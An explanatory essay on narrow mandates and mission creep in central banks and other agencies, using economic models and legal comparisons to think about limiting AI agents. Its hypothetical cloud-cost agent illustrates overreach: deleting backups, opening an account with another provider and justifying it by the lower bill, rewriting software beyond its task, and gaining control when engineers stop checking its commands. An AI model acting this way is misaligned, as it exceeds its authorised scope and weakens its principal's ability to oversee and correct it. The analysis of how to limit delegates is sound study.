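# Narrow mandates and mission creep in independent agencies, and what they teach about limiting AI agents

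## What is a narrow mandate, and what counts as mission creep?

An independent agency is a public body that elected politicians cannot direct from day to day. Central banks are the most powerful examples, and competition authorities and financial regulators are others. Legislatures often try to limit an agency by giving it a narrow mandate, which is a written instruction to pursue one goal, or a few ranked goals, and no others. Mission creep happens when an agency expands what it does or controls beyond what the legislature authorised, usually in small steps. American newspapers began using the phrase in 1993 about the United Nations mission in Somalia, and critics of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) later adopted it. AI agents are software that firms give whole tasks and the means to carry them out, and they now raise the same worry.

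In delegation, a principal gives instructions, which it can change or withdraw, and a delegate acts under them. Britain's Parliament is a principal, and the Bank of England is its delegate. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, defines price stability as a specific inflation target, which *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) confirmed as 2% a year for consumer prices. Parliament could in principle write far more detailed instructions, but new situations keep arising and legislators have little time for monetary policy. Van 't Klooster argues in *Central Banks* (2025) that a statute that tried to settle every choice would defeat the purpose of delegating.

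In a hypothetical AI example, a firm rents computers from a cloud provider by the hour and tells an AI agent to cut the monthly bill by a fifth without slowing the firm's website. The firm is the principal, the agent is the delegate, and the instruction is a narrow mandate.

A principal who issues a narrow mandate may still care about many things. In a joint statement with the Canadian government, the Bank of Canada (2026) described the purpose of monetary policy as the economic and financial well-being of Canadians, and low, stable and predictable inflation as the best contribution monetary policy can make to it. The government keeps the broad purpose and the central bank gets an inflation target, which is 2% until December 2031, the midpoint of a range from 1% to 3%, according to the Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*. The economic case for limiting a powerful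 central bank to such a narrow task rests largely on the temptation of elected governments to let inflation rise for short-term gain.

### What a central bank does and what an AI agent does

The public cannot open accounts at a central bank, which the Bank of Canada's *What is a central bank* (2024) calls "the bank for banks". Most of the money people spend is deposits that commercial banks create when they make loans, so a central bank influences prices indirectly, by making it cheaper or more expensive for those banks to lend.

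A central bank's ordinary instrument, or permitted means, is a policy interest rate, which governs what commercial banks earn on money they hold at the central bank or pay to borrow from it. When the rate goes up, mortgages and business loans cost more, households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Economists call this causal path a transmission channel. A central bank also buys and sells bonds, mostly government debt. Heavy buying raises bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. In a panic, when depositors rush to withdraw and other lenders hold back, it lends to banks against collateral so that they do not fail for lack of cash.

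An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps. The model receives the instruction and a description of the tools, then writes a request, perhaps for last month's bill. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next request. The loop continues until the model or somebody else stops it. The tools are the AI agent's instruments, and in the cloud example they might include a billing report, a switch that turns servers off, and a command line, which gives access to almost everything a computer can do.

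A command line is a general-purpose instrument, meaning that it can serve many goals besides the one the principal granted it for. So can a central bank's balance sheet, the account of what it owns and owes, because a central bank can create the money it uses to buy assets. Principals therefore also define a scope, the set of actions and resources they authorise for a task. Turning off idle test servers may be within the AI agent's scope while deleting the firm's backups is not, even though the agent can do both from the same command line and both lower the bill. An action outside the scope is overreach.

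### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the means

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished two kinds of independence using terms that economists still use. A central bank has goal independence when it can set the final goals of monetary policy, such as by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to reach its goals, whoever set them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government spelled out its goals. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither, though Debelle and Fischer concede in a footnote that it would still make some technical decisions about how to hit that rate.

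Like New Zealand, the firm in the cloud example fixed the target and left the method open. A script that turns off the same list of servers every evening resembles the money-growth rule, while an instruction to "improve our operations" would leave much of both the target and the method open.

Most real central banks fall between the extremes. Congress gave the US Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but no guidance on what to do when they conflict, and the Federal Reserve itself decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) describes this as substantial but incomplete goal independence. The Bank of England has less, because the Treasury must define price stability at least once a year, a duty that HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) traces to the 1998 Act.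 When inflation was 3.3% in March 2026, the Bank could not declare 3% acceptable. The remit requires the Bank to explain itself whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, so the Bank of England (2026) set out what had gone wrong and how it planned to return inflation to 2%.

Some writers use "goal independence" in nearly the opposite way. EconoFact also reports research that credits central banks with the most goal independence when their mandate is price stability alone, on the ground that such a mandate shields them from political pressure. Debelle and Fischer's definition concerns freedom to choose the goal rather than freedom from interference, so by their definition such a bank has no goal independence if the government wrote the target. Freedom to choose the goal matters more to a principal who fears that a delegate will widen its own task.

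A delegate that cannot set its own goals still has a lot to decide. Van 't Klooster divides monetary policy into four steps. First, somebody has to turn the goal into measurable objectives. Second, somebody has to choose a strategy, meaning which variable to steer and with which instruments. Third, a committee sets the level of that variable at its regular meetings. Fourth, traders buy, sell and lend to bring it about. Van 't Klooster uses these steps to dispute the usual justification of central bank independence, which he associates with the former central banker Paul Tucker. The justification is that officials receive clearly defined instruments for clearly defined goals and make only technical choices. That description fits the committee's meetings best, but even there the members have incomplete knowledge of the economy.

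Mandates also differ in how tightly they restrict the means an agency can use, so a mandate with a narrow goal can still allow a wide range of instruments. Before the euro, the German Bundesbank's mandate specified in great detail which assets it could trade. The European Central Bank, which took over its monetary policy, has a far more general power to trade in financial markets, and its Governing Council can add other methods by a two-thirds majority.

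### Written authority and effective control

Goals, instruments and scope all describe what a delegate may do. Effective control is what it can determine in practice, whatever its written authority. The two differ even in well-run organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a simple model of how they differ, calling the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

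In the model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several, or none. The superior can always overrule. Each of them spends effort to find out what the projects are worth; the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice might be worse. The subordinate's favourite therefore goes ahead, on the subordinate's word, with probability

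(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the subordinate is informed 80% of the time and the superior 50% of the time. The subordinate then decides in 40% of cases. If the rules stay the same but the superior takes on so much other work that she is informed only 10% of the time, the subordinate decides in 72% of cases.

Whether she should mind depends on how far the two want the same thing. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, the average fraction of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

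*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

With *α* at 0.9, the overload in the example lowers this from 0.86*B* to about 0.75*B*. With *α* at 0.5, it falls from 0.70*B* to 0.46*B*. The example overstates the loss somewhat because it holds *e* fixed. In the model, a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects, which is the reason to loosen control.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates include an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, and oversight split among several superiors. They were writing about people, who have careers and perks to protect, and AI agents may or may not have anything comparable. But the argument requires only that a delegate's proposals sometimes differ from what an informed principal would choose. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands without reading them has formal authority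 over the cloud account but little real authority.

### Three kinds of growth

A delegate's goals can grow. In 2018 New Zealand amended its central bank law to add "maximum sustainable employment" to the bank's existing goal of price stability, and in 2021 the government told the bank to assess how its decisions affected the official policy on house prices. The bank went back to inflation alone in 2023, as EconoFact recounts. A comparable case would be an AI agent that was asked to save a firm money and started rewriting the firm's software to make it more reliable.

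An agency can also keep the same goals but take on new instruments. In 2009 the Bank of England set up a fund, the Asset Purchase Facility, to buy assets on a large scale, and the Treasury agreed to cover its losses. The fund still held government bonds in May 2026 (Bank of England, 2026). The argument for such a programme is that buying bonds lowers long-term interest rates, which encourages spending and moves inflation towards the target. A delegate that can describe a plausible chain of effects can present almost any new activity as service to the old goal, and the principal may find it hard to tell a sound argument from a convenient one. An AI agent that used its command line to open an account with a cheaper provider could similarly justify doing so by pointing to the lower bill.

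Effective control can also increase while goals and instruments stay the same. Central banks routinely lend to commercial banks, and most of these loans matter little. But when customers withdraw their deposits and markets stop providing funding, the same loan, under the same rules, can determine whether a bank survives. Similarly, the cloud agent gains control if the firm moves its payroll and customer records onto the servers the agent already manages, or if the engineers stop checking its requests. This kind of growth is the hardest to see because no statute, contract or list of permissions changes.

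An agency's policies can have side effects outside its mandate. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's bond purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and an average of £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. The Bank had no goal for the distribution of wealth, and affecting it is not the same as controlling it. But a delegate that can choose between instruments with different side effects has some say over who gains.

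### Creep, push and the missing baseline

Some of this growth is not mission creep but mission push, in which a delegate's tasks grow because its principal or outside events add to them. New Zealand's central bank, for example, gained an employment goal because the legislature imposed one. The term "mission push" comes from a study of the IMF, *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004), which traced the conditions that the Fund attaches to its loans. The Fund's founding articles of 1944 made no provision for such conditions. Peru's first loan agreement, in 1954, ran to two pages and had no explicit performance criteria. The 1963 agreement set targets for the budget and the money supply. By 1993, Peru's agreement ran to thirteen pages and also covered privatisation, trade and labour law. Across all programmes, the average number of conditions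 on the structure of a borrower's economy rose from 2 in 1987 to 16 in 1997.

The Fund's defence was that its articles mention high employment and income among its purposes. Joseph Gold, its chief lawyer for many years, answered that neither logic nor law allowed it to turn a purpose into jurisdiction over economic growth. Babb and Buira conclude that the later expansion came mainly from outside, from the US Treasury, and is better described as "mission push", although the Fund's argument looks like creep by reinterpretation. The distinction affects the remedy, because tighter rules on the staff would do little about a powerful member government that keeps asking for more.

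People generally use the term "mission creep" more loosely. For example, *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence* (Lastra, 2024) covers both the powers that central banks gained in law and those they gained in practice. Under the stricter definition, a power that the legislature knowingly granted is not creep, however large. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a finance ministry consents to a new instrument on which the legislature never voted.

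Any charge of mission creep also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the charge holds. Under its 1694 charter, the Bank of England's mission was to promote "the public Good and Benefit of our People", although Lastra notes that the founders' actual purpose was to finance the government, mostly in wartime. Hardly anything the Bank has done since would count as creep against a mission that broad. Critics can instead measure its actions against the ranked objectives in the 1998 Act. An AI agent's baseline is its instruction and the permissions that came with it. If the instruction is vague, the permissions may be the only baseline.

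A principal can limit a delegate by narrowing its goal, its instruments, or both. A narrow goal makes results easier to judge but leaves the choice of method open. Narrow instruments restrict the methods, though a single general-purpose instrument may still allow many of them. Both limits are formal, and a delegate's effective control can grow without any formal change. Does either limit, or both together, restrict what a capable delegate comes to control?

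## Why give a central bank one goal and few instruments?

The economists who made the case for narrow mandates were concerned less with power than with explaining why well-meaning governments kept producing inflation that nobody wanted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a policymaker who always makes the best decision available at the time can do worse than one who must follow a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best beforehand stops being best once people have acted on it.

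Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses stand, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. People who foresee this go ahead and build, and the government ends up paying for protection that a law against building would have made unnecessary. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, cancelling its patent would let everyone use it more cheaply, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Few people propose deciding case by case whether to cancel patents, and Kydland and Prescott thought that monetary policy should also follow rules rather than be decided case by case.

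### The inflation that nobody wanted

Kydland and Prescott sketched the monetary case, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, worked it out in full. The usual textbook version starts from a loss that society wants to keep small:

*L* = ½[π² + λ(*y* − *ȳ* − *k*)²].

Here π is inflation in per cent, *y* is output, and *ȳ* is the normal level of output, where the economy settles when inflation holds no surprises. Society would like output to be *k* points above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Barro and Gordon's reason for a positive *k* is that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the level society would choose. Output follows

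*y* = *ȳ* + *a*(π − πᵉ) + ε,

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and ε is a shock that averages zero, such as a jump in the price of oil. When prices rise faster than workers expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. The number *a* measures how strongly output responds.

This example uses *a* = 0.5, *k* = 4 and λ = 2, and leaves out shocks for now. If everyone expects zero inflation and the central bank delivers it, the loss is 16, all because output is below the bank's target. If expectations stay at zero, the bank can cut the loss to 10.7 by creating surprise inflation of about 2.7%, which raises output by 1.3 points. Workers and firms can do the same calculation, so they will expect 2.7%, and the bank's best choice then becomes 3.6%. Expectations keep rising until the harm from a little more surprise inflation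 would equal the gain from higher output.

To find where the process stops, set the cost of slightly more inflation equal to the benefit. The bank chooses π so that

π = λ*a*[*k* − *a*(π − πᵉ) − ε].

The shock is zero on average, and the bank cannot fool people systematically, so on average π equals πᵉ. Those terms drop out, leaving

average inflation = λ*ak*,

which is 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4%. Output is at its normal level, just as it would have been with zero inflation, and the loss is 24 instead of 16. Barro and Gordon's own version uses unemployment in place of output, and in it average inflation also rises with the normal rate of unemployment.

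Kydland and Prescott say that their case against discretion does not depend on officials being "stupid or evil". They assume that society agrees on its goals and that officials share them. Their case does depend on the public forecasting policy well, and they admit that economists were still debating whether people's forecasts were rational. A policymaker who faces the same public year after year may also keep inflation down to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give an example in which reputation partly substitutes for a rule. Inflation ends up between the ideal level and the discretionary level, and is closer to the discretionary level when the policymaker cares less about the future.

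Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a simple rule that the public could understand, so that any departure from it would be obvious. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary rules that took effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to use them for a quick surprise. Debelle and Fischer point out that such a rule needs only a technical institute to carry it out, not an independent central bank. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to bind policy, but it isn't enough on its own to justify delegating policy to a powerful body.

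### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

A fixed rule for inflation takes no account of shocks. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed keeping discretion but giving it to a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does. In the model, such a banker has a lower λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 2, average inflation falls from 4% to 1%.

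Society pays for this when a shock arrives. Solving the model with the shock included shows that output departs from its normal level by

ε / (1 + λ*a*²).

Suppose higher oil prices would on their own reduce output by 3 points. A banker with λ = 2 lets inflation rise by an extra 2 points to limit the loss, and output falls by 3/1.5 = 2 points. The conservative banker allows only 0.7 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 3/1.125, or about 2.7 points.

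The table compares these two bankers with one who ignores output and with an ideal rule. The last column shows society's expected loss, using society's weight of 2 in every row and assuming that shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Who or what decides | Average inflation | Fall in output after a shock of −3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight (λ = 2) | 4% | 2.0 points | 30.0 |
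| Conservative banker (λ = 0.5) | 1% | 2.7 points | 23.8 |
| Banker who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0% | 3.0 points | 25.0 |
| Ideal rule: zero average inflation, shocks cushioned as society would wish | 0% | 2.0 points | 22.0 |

Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so a banker who ignores output does worse than a moderately conservative one. The right amount of conservatism depends on the size of the shocks. If their standard deviation were above about 7 points, society would do better with a banker whose λ matched its own than with one whose λ was 0.5. In *Conservative Central Banks*, Hughes Hallett and Proske put numbers to Rogoff's model and found that the best degree of conservatism was almost twice what society would have chosen, but lower for economies with volatile output.

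So a model that economists often cite in favour of a single goal does not support having only one. It also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop trying to push output above normal. Average inflation is λ*ak*, which disappears when *k* is zero, so a banker who did this while keeping society's weight of 2 would match the ideal rule in the table. On this reading, the trouble comes from pursuing an output goal that monetary policy cannot achieve, and a bank could safely have two goals if the second were modest. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a well-designed inflation target can also remove the average excess, and that giving this target to a conservative central bank can match the ideal rule.

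Rogoff's scheme also assumes that a legislature can hand control of money to the banker and leave it there. A government that can dismiss the banker next month will again be tempted to inflate. But complete insulation from the government is not ideal either. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. It never overrules the banker, but the threat makes the banker respond more strongly to large shocks.

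Debelle and Fischer's own model adds a finance ministry that sets taxes. A central bank that ignores output delivers zero inflation, but the government then loses the revenue it gets from creating money. It therefore has to raise taxes that discourage production, and society may end up worse off.

### How many instruments a goal needs

The central bank in the model wants zero inflation and high output, but it controls only the rate of inflation. Tinbergen (1952) had analysed the general problem 25 years earlier in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*. His result, now known as Tinbergen's rule, is that a policymaker needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) explain in *The theory of economic policy* that the instruments must be independent because a policymaker with enough of them can still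 fail if they cannot produce separate effects.

Imagine a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants to raise output by 1% and improve its balance of payments, roughly the money flowing in from abroad minus the money flowing out, by 1% of output. The treasury controls public spending, *g*, and the central bank controls the interest rate, *i*. Extra spending raises output but draws in imports, while higher interest rates depress output but attract foreign capital. With invented numbers,

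change in output = 2*g* − *i*

change in payments balance = −*g* + 2*i*.

The treasury could get the extra output through spending alone, with *g* = 0.5, but the payments balance would worsen by 0.5. With both instruments, *g* = 1 and *i* = 1 hit both targets. If raising interest rates had exactly the same effects as cutting spending, the two would act as one instrument, and no combination could hit both targets.

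Tinbergen's rule concerns whether a solution exists, not how two separate institutions would find it. Mundell (1962) addressed the second question in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*. He proposed assigning each instrument to the goal it influences most directly. With a fixed exchange rate, that means using monetary policy for the balance of payments and fiscal policy for domestic output and employment.

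In the example, suppose the treasury watches only output, the central bank watches only the payments balance, and they take turns. The treasury sets *g* at 0.5, the bank responds with *i* = 0.75, the treasury moves to 0.875, and the two approach the solution without consulting each other. If they swap targets, the bank cuts the interest rate by 1 point to raise output, which worsens the payments balance by 2. The treasury cuts spending by 3 to repair the balance, and output drops to 5 below where it started. The bank then has to cut the interest rate to 7 points below its starting level, and the payments balance falls to 11 below its own starting level. Each institution hits its own target every time it moves, but does more and more damage to the other's. *The Nobel Prize* (2009), a blog post on Mundell's work, says that in a real economy the result would be steadily rising unemployment and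 a deteriorating balance of payments.

Mundell's result is a reason to pair a narrow goal with an instrument suited to it. Two bodies with such pairings can work with little coordination, which helps because governments can coordinate only a limited number of policies at once.

But Tinbergen's rule sets a minimum number of instruments and no maximum. Tinbergen called a policy indeterminate when more than one course would meet its targets, and thought the policymaker should then specify the target more exactly. Suppose the country in the example cares only about raising output by 1% and gives both instruments to one body. That body can choose *g* = 0.5 and *i* = 0, or *g* = 1 and *i* = 1, or *g* = 3 and *i* = 5. All three options hit the output target, but they change the payments balance by −0.5, +1 and +7 respectively. By choosing among them, the body also decides the payments balance, although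 nobody assigned it that goal. A delegate with one narrow goal and more instruments than it needs can thus gain effective control over something outside its mandate.

The rule also doesn't account for the size of an instrument. A central bank allowed to buy ten billion pounds of bonds has as many instruments as one allowed to buy a trillion.

A legislature can still use the rule to argue for few instruments. A body with one target needs only one instrument that works, so the legislature can withhold the others without hurting performance. This holds only while the instrument works and its effects are well known. A policymaker who is unsure of the effects does better to use several instruments, much as an investor spreads money over several assets. An instrument can also reach its limit, as when interest rates are near zero and a central bank can hardly cut them further.

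Tinbergen's original analysis assumed that the economy does not react to policy, an assumption that Kydland and Prescott attacked. Acocella and colleagues describe later work that revives his comparison of instruments with targets for settings where several players have conflicting aims. If one player has at least as many independent instruments as targets and the others have too few, that player gets its preferred value for any target they share, and the others' policies do not affect that target. If two players both have enough instruments but want different values for a shared target, the game has no equilibrium. In these models, the instruments that make a delegate effective can also let it prevail over a principal that wants something different and has too few instruments of its own.

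### Effort, reputation and several tasks

In the models so far, the delegate works as hard as it can at whatever goal it has. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, drop that assumption and ask what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. Suppose a banking supervisor has to process licence applications and also spot banks that may fail in ten years' time. The employer can count licences, but can't easily tell how well the supervisor judges distant failures. If the supervisor's pay depends on licences, they lose money for each hour they spend looking for weak banks. In the extreme case, where an hour on either task is equally tiring, even a small reward for licences leads the supervisor to put all their effort into them. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the two tasks to different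 people.

Central banks also have some tasks that are easier to measure than others. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, while weaknesses in the financial system may stay hidden until a crisis. If a legislature judges one body on both inflation and financial stability, that body will tend to focus on inflation. The model therefore supports giving the two jobs to separate bodies more than it supports a single goal, since somebody still has to do the work that is hard to measure.

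Officials seldom earn bonuses for hitting targets, but they care what people think of them. The second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) analyses agencies on that basis. Outsiders judge an official's talent from results, which also depend on effort and luck, so the official works hard to improve that judgement. In a simple case where talent and luck vary equally, doing one unit better on a single task raises the outsiders' estimate of talent by half a unit. With two such tasks, the same improvement on either one raises the estimate by only a third of a unit, and with three tasks by a quarter, because the outsiders have other results to go on. The reward for an extra hour's work shrinks with each added task, so total effort falls.

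Vague missions weaken an official's incentives further, because outsiders who do not know which task the official focused on cannot tell whether a poor result reflects poor ability or attention to something else.

Garriga and Rodriguez (2025), in *Balancing Act or Policy Pitfall*, apply similar reasoning to central banks that must promote both price stability and employment. Such a bank has fewer instruments than goals, and monetary policy is too blunt to affect the labour market for long. They argue that repeated failure on employment can damage the bank's reputation and credibility, which it needs to keep inflation expectations steady. They also doubt that the usual justification for independence extends to the second goal. A conservative banker may correct politicians' bias towards inflation, but it is less clear why that banker's preferences should decide how much unemployment to accept.

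### Performance, accountability and power

Most of these arguments concern performance. Kydland and Prescott, Rogoff, Tinbergen and Mundell study whether policy will reach its goals, and Holmström and Milgrom study whether effort will go where the principal wants it. In Rogoff's model the central banker can only choose a rate of inflation, and cannot acquire new instruments, take over another body's work or reinterpret the mandate. The case for a narrow goal would therefore be just as strong if delegates never tried to widen their control, and it is no evidence that a narrow goal would stop a delegate that tried.

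Two arguments for a narrow mandate concern accountability. Kydland and Prescott preferred rules simple enough that any departure would be easy to see, and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole found that officials are easier to judge when their missions are focused. But a bank that hit its published inflation target by using powers nobody had authorised would still look successful.

Arguments about containing power come more from lawyers and political scientists. Garriga and Rodriguez report the principle that, for agencies with narrow mandates, "everything not authorized is prohibited". This principle restricts actions directly instead of relying on the goal to restrict them. Lastra links the narrow central banks of the 1990s to both Tinbergen's rule and time inconsistency, and notes that legislators also adopted legal limits on central banks' support for government finances. Such a limit rules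 out one use of the balance sheet, even if that use would help meet the inflation target.

Even this limit can be justified by its economic results. In Debelle and Fischer's model, society is worse off when the finance ministry can decide how large a deficit the central bank must finance, provided that the bank is more averse to inflation than the ministry. The prohibition protects the central bank from the government at least as much as it protects the public from the bank. A legislature that also feared the bank would expand its own role would have to set further limits on the bank's powers.

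## How does the law set the limits, and who enforces them?

The legal limits on central banks can vary widely. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made the governor alone answerable for inflation, under a contract with the finance minister. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997 and put the change into law the next year. European Union governments wrote the mandate of the European Central Bank (ECB) into a treaty. Congress created the US Federal Reserve, or Fed, in 1913 and set its present goals in 1977.

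| | New Zealand, as of 1989 | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Price stability | Price stability; subject to that, the government's economic policy | Price stability; subject to that, the EU's general economic policies | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, unranked |
| Who sets the target | Minister and governor, by contract | Treasury | The ECB | The Fed |
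| Permitted instruments | Mostly the bank's choice; the minister may direct its currency dealing | Mostly the Bank's choice | Market trading and secured lending; others by a two-thirds vote | Lending to banks; buying assets of listed kinds, mainly government and agency debt |
| Main prohibition | No general ban on lending to the government | No general ban on lending to the government | No credit to governments, and no buying debt directly from them (Article 123) | Buys Treasury debt only in the open market |
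| Reporting | Policy statement at least every six months | Minutes, regular reports, and an open letter after a large miss | Annual report to the European Parliament and governments | Report and testimony to Congress, now twice a year |
| Sanction | Dismissal of the governor for inadequate performance | Publicity; dismissal only for long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness | A court may retire a board member for serious misconduct | The president may remove a governor "for cause" |

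Three of the four laws put price stability first, but none limits the central bank to a single tool, such as the interest rate. Article 123 of the EU treaty sets the strictest limit on the tools a bank can use. It bars the ECB from buying a bond directly from the Italian government, for example, but lets it buy the same bond from an investor who bought it from the government earlier. Large purchases of this kind later led to years of litigation.

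Custom limits agencies in some areas where statutes do not. Central banks rarely lend to households or ordinary firms, although van 't Klooster notes that the law often does not strictly forbid it. Other officials and commentators would condemn a central bank that tried. Van 't Klooster calls this narrow choice of instruments a constitutional convention. Such a convention lasts only as long as people are willing to condemn those who break it.

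An agency can also stop following a written instruction that is still law. The 1977 amendment requires the Fed to keep the growth of money and credit in line with the economy's long-run potential. The Fed stopped announcing ranges for money growth in 2000, and Congress has neither repealed the instruction nor enforced it.

### Missing a target and exceeding a power

New Zealand's contract, the Policy Targets Agreement, had the toughest sanction of the four. The first agreement, in 1990, called for inflation between 0% and 2% by the end of 1992, and the minister could have the governor dismissed for missing that target. Inflation went above 2% in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. A new coalition then widened the range to 0–3%.

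Britain relies on embarrassment instead. When inflation misses the target by a large margin in either direction, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and saying how long the Bank expects the problem to last. Mervyn King wrote the first one in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%, almost ten years after the Bank gained its independence. Letters became common after the financial crisis, which probably made each one less embarrassing.

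Both sanctions apply when inflation misses its target. If inflation is on target, a central bank can start using a power in a way the legislature never expected without triggering either sanction. These laws were written to stop a central bank from doing its job badly, and they are much less effective at preventing a competent bank from expanding its role.

### New Zealand changes the mandate three times

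The elected government, not the bank, made New Zealand's later changes, and it used two different routes. In December 2018 Parliament amended the 1989 Act to add the employment goal. The amendment also moved decisions from the governor alone to a committee, and replaced the contract with a remit issued by the minister. As a result, the goal was harder to measure and it was more difficult to hold one person responsible.

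In 2021, when house prices were rising fast, the finance minister, Grant Robertson, issued the housing instruction by rewriting the remit, which did not require a vote in Parliament. The committee now had to explain itself on housing, a subject the statute did not mention. House prices did not become a target, though, and the committee could still decide how much weight to give them.

After the 2023 election, a new government took office in late November and repealed the employment goal before the end of the year. That left price stability as the only economic objective of monetary policy, as in 1989. New Zealand has a single chamber of parliament and no written constitution that overrides ordinary law, so a government with a majority can rewrite its central bank's mandate in weeks. This lets a government quickly correct a bank that has strayed from its mandate, but it also lets a government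 quickly give new tasks to a bank that has done nothing wrong.

### What should a legislature hand over?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a set of tests for such decisions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He starts from the constitutional argument that ministers in particular should not control the printing of money, because they could then spend without asking parliament for taxes. But unelected officials who control it also hold a power to tax, because surprise inflation takes wealth from savers and gives it to borrowers. Tucker therefore wants strict conditions on the powers these officials are given.

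Some of the conditions concern whether to delegate at all. The legislature should be able to state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it. The public's preferences about that goal should be fairly settled, and politicians should have the kind of difficulty sticking to it that Kydland and Prescott described. There should be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses, since those belong to elected politicians.

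Other conditions require the law to set out the agency's purposes, its powers and the procedures for using them. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and report in a way that lets legislators judge both its conduct and the design of the regime. The law should also settle in advance what happens in an emergency. Tucker would not let a central bank exceed its powers even then, so it needs contingency plans that stay within its mandate. He also wants the bank's balance sheet to be as small and simple as its objectives allow, which is one of the few proposals in this literature to limit the size of an instrument as well as its kind.

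Tucker would rather give a central bank a precise goal than a precise formula for setting the interest rate, because legislators cannot supervise something they do not understand. Most could tell a voter why low inflation is good, but few could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate", an estimate that most such formulas need. By this standard, Britain's 2% inflation target does well. The Fed's three goals do badly because they are unranked, and almost any decision the Fed makes will serve at least one of them.

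The economist John Cochrane puts more weight on limiting tools. His *Central Bank Independence* (2025) argues that independence is not good in itself and has to come with accountability, a limited mandate and limited tools. Independence is supposed to let a government commit itself in advance, and Cochrane thinks the present Fed needs stronger limits to achieve that. If a legislature narrowed only the goal, an agency with more tools than the goal required could use the spare ones to settle other matters. Someone outside the central bank still has to decide whether a new operation counts as a new tool, because the bank will usually describe it as a new use of an old one.

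Van 't Klooster doubts that any mandate can be clear enough to keep politics out. Even the plainest mandates need interpreting. The Bank of Japan Act, for example, makes price stability the aim but requires monetary policy to be compatible with the government's basic economic stance, and someone has to decide what counts as compatible. The ECB's treaty goal has not changed since the bank opened, yet the bank has defined price stability as inflation below 2%, then as "below, but close to, 2%", and since 2021 as 2%, with inflation above or below that target considered equally undesirable. Each definition implied a different trade-off between borrowers and savers, and no parliament voted on any of them. Van 't Klooster adds that central bankers tend to present such choices as dictated by law.

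This is a good objection to the claim that officials only carry out instructions, but a weaker one to narrow mandates, because some designs leave officials much less choice than others. Britain gives the Treasury the decision that the ECB makes for itself, and a ban on direct lending to governments leaves less to interpret than a duty to support their policies. Van 't Klooster also regards some delegation as almost unavoidable and often desirable. The objection does mean that somebody has to keep watching how the bank interprets its mandate after the legislature has written it.

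### Two American rulings on dismissal

In the United States, the argument over who oversees independent agencies has centred on the president's power to fire their officials. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about that power, with opposite results.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not restrict the president's reasons for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner without alleging any of these, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues on behalf of the United States. The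 majority considered these to be executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, and so held that the restriction violated the separation of powers. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the commissioners' protection.

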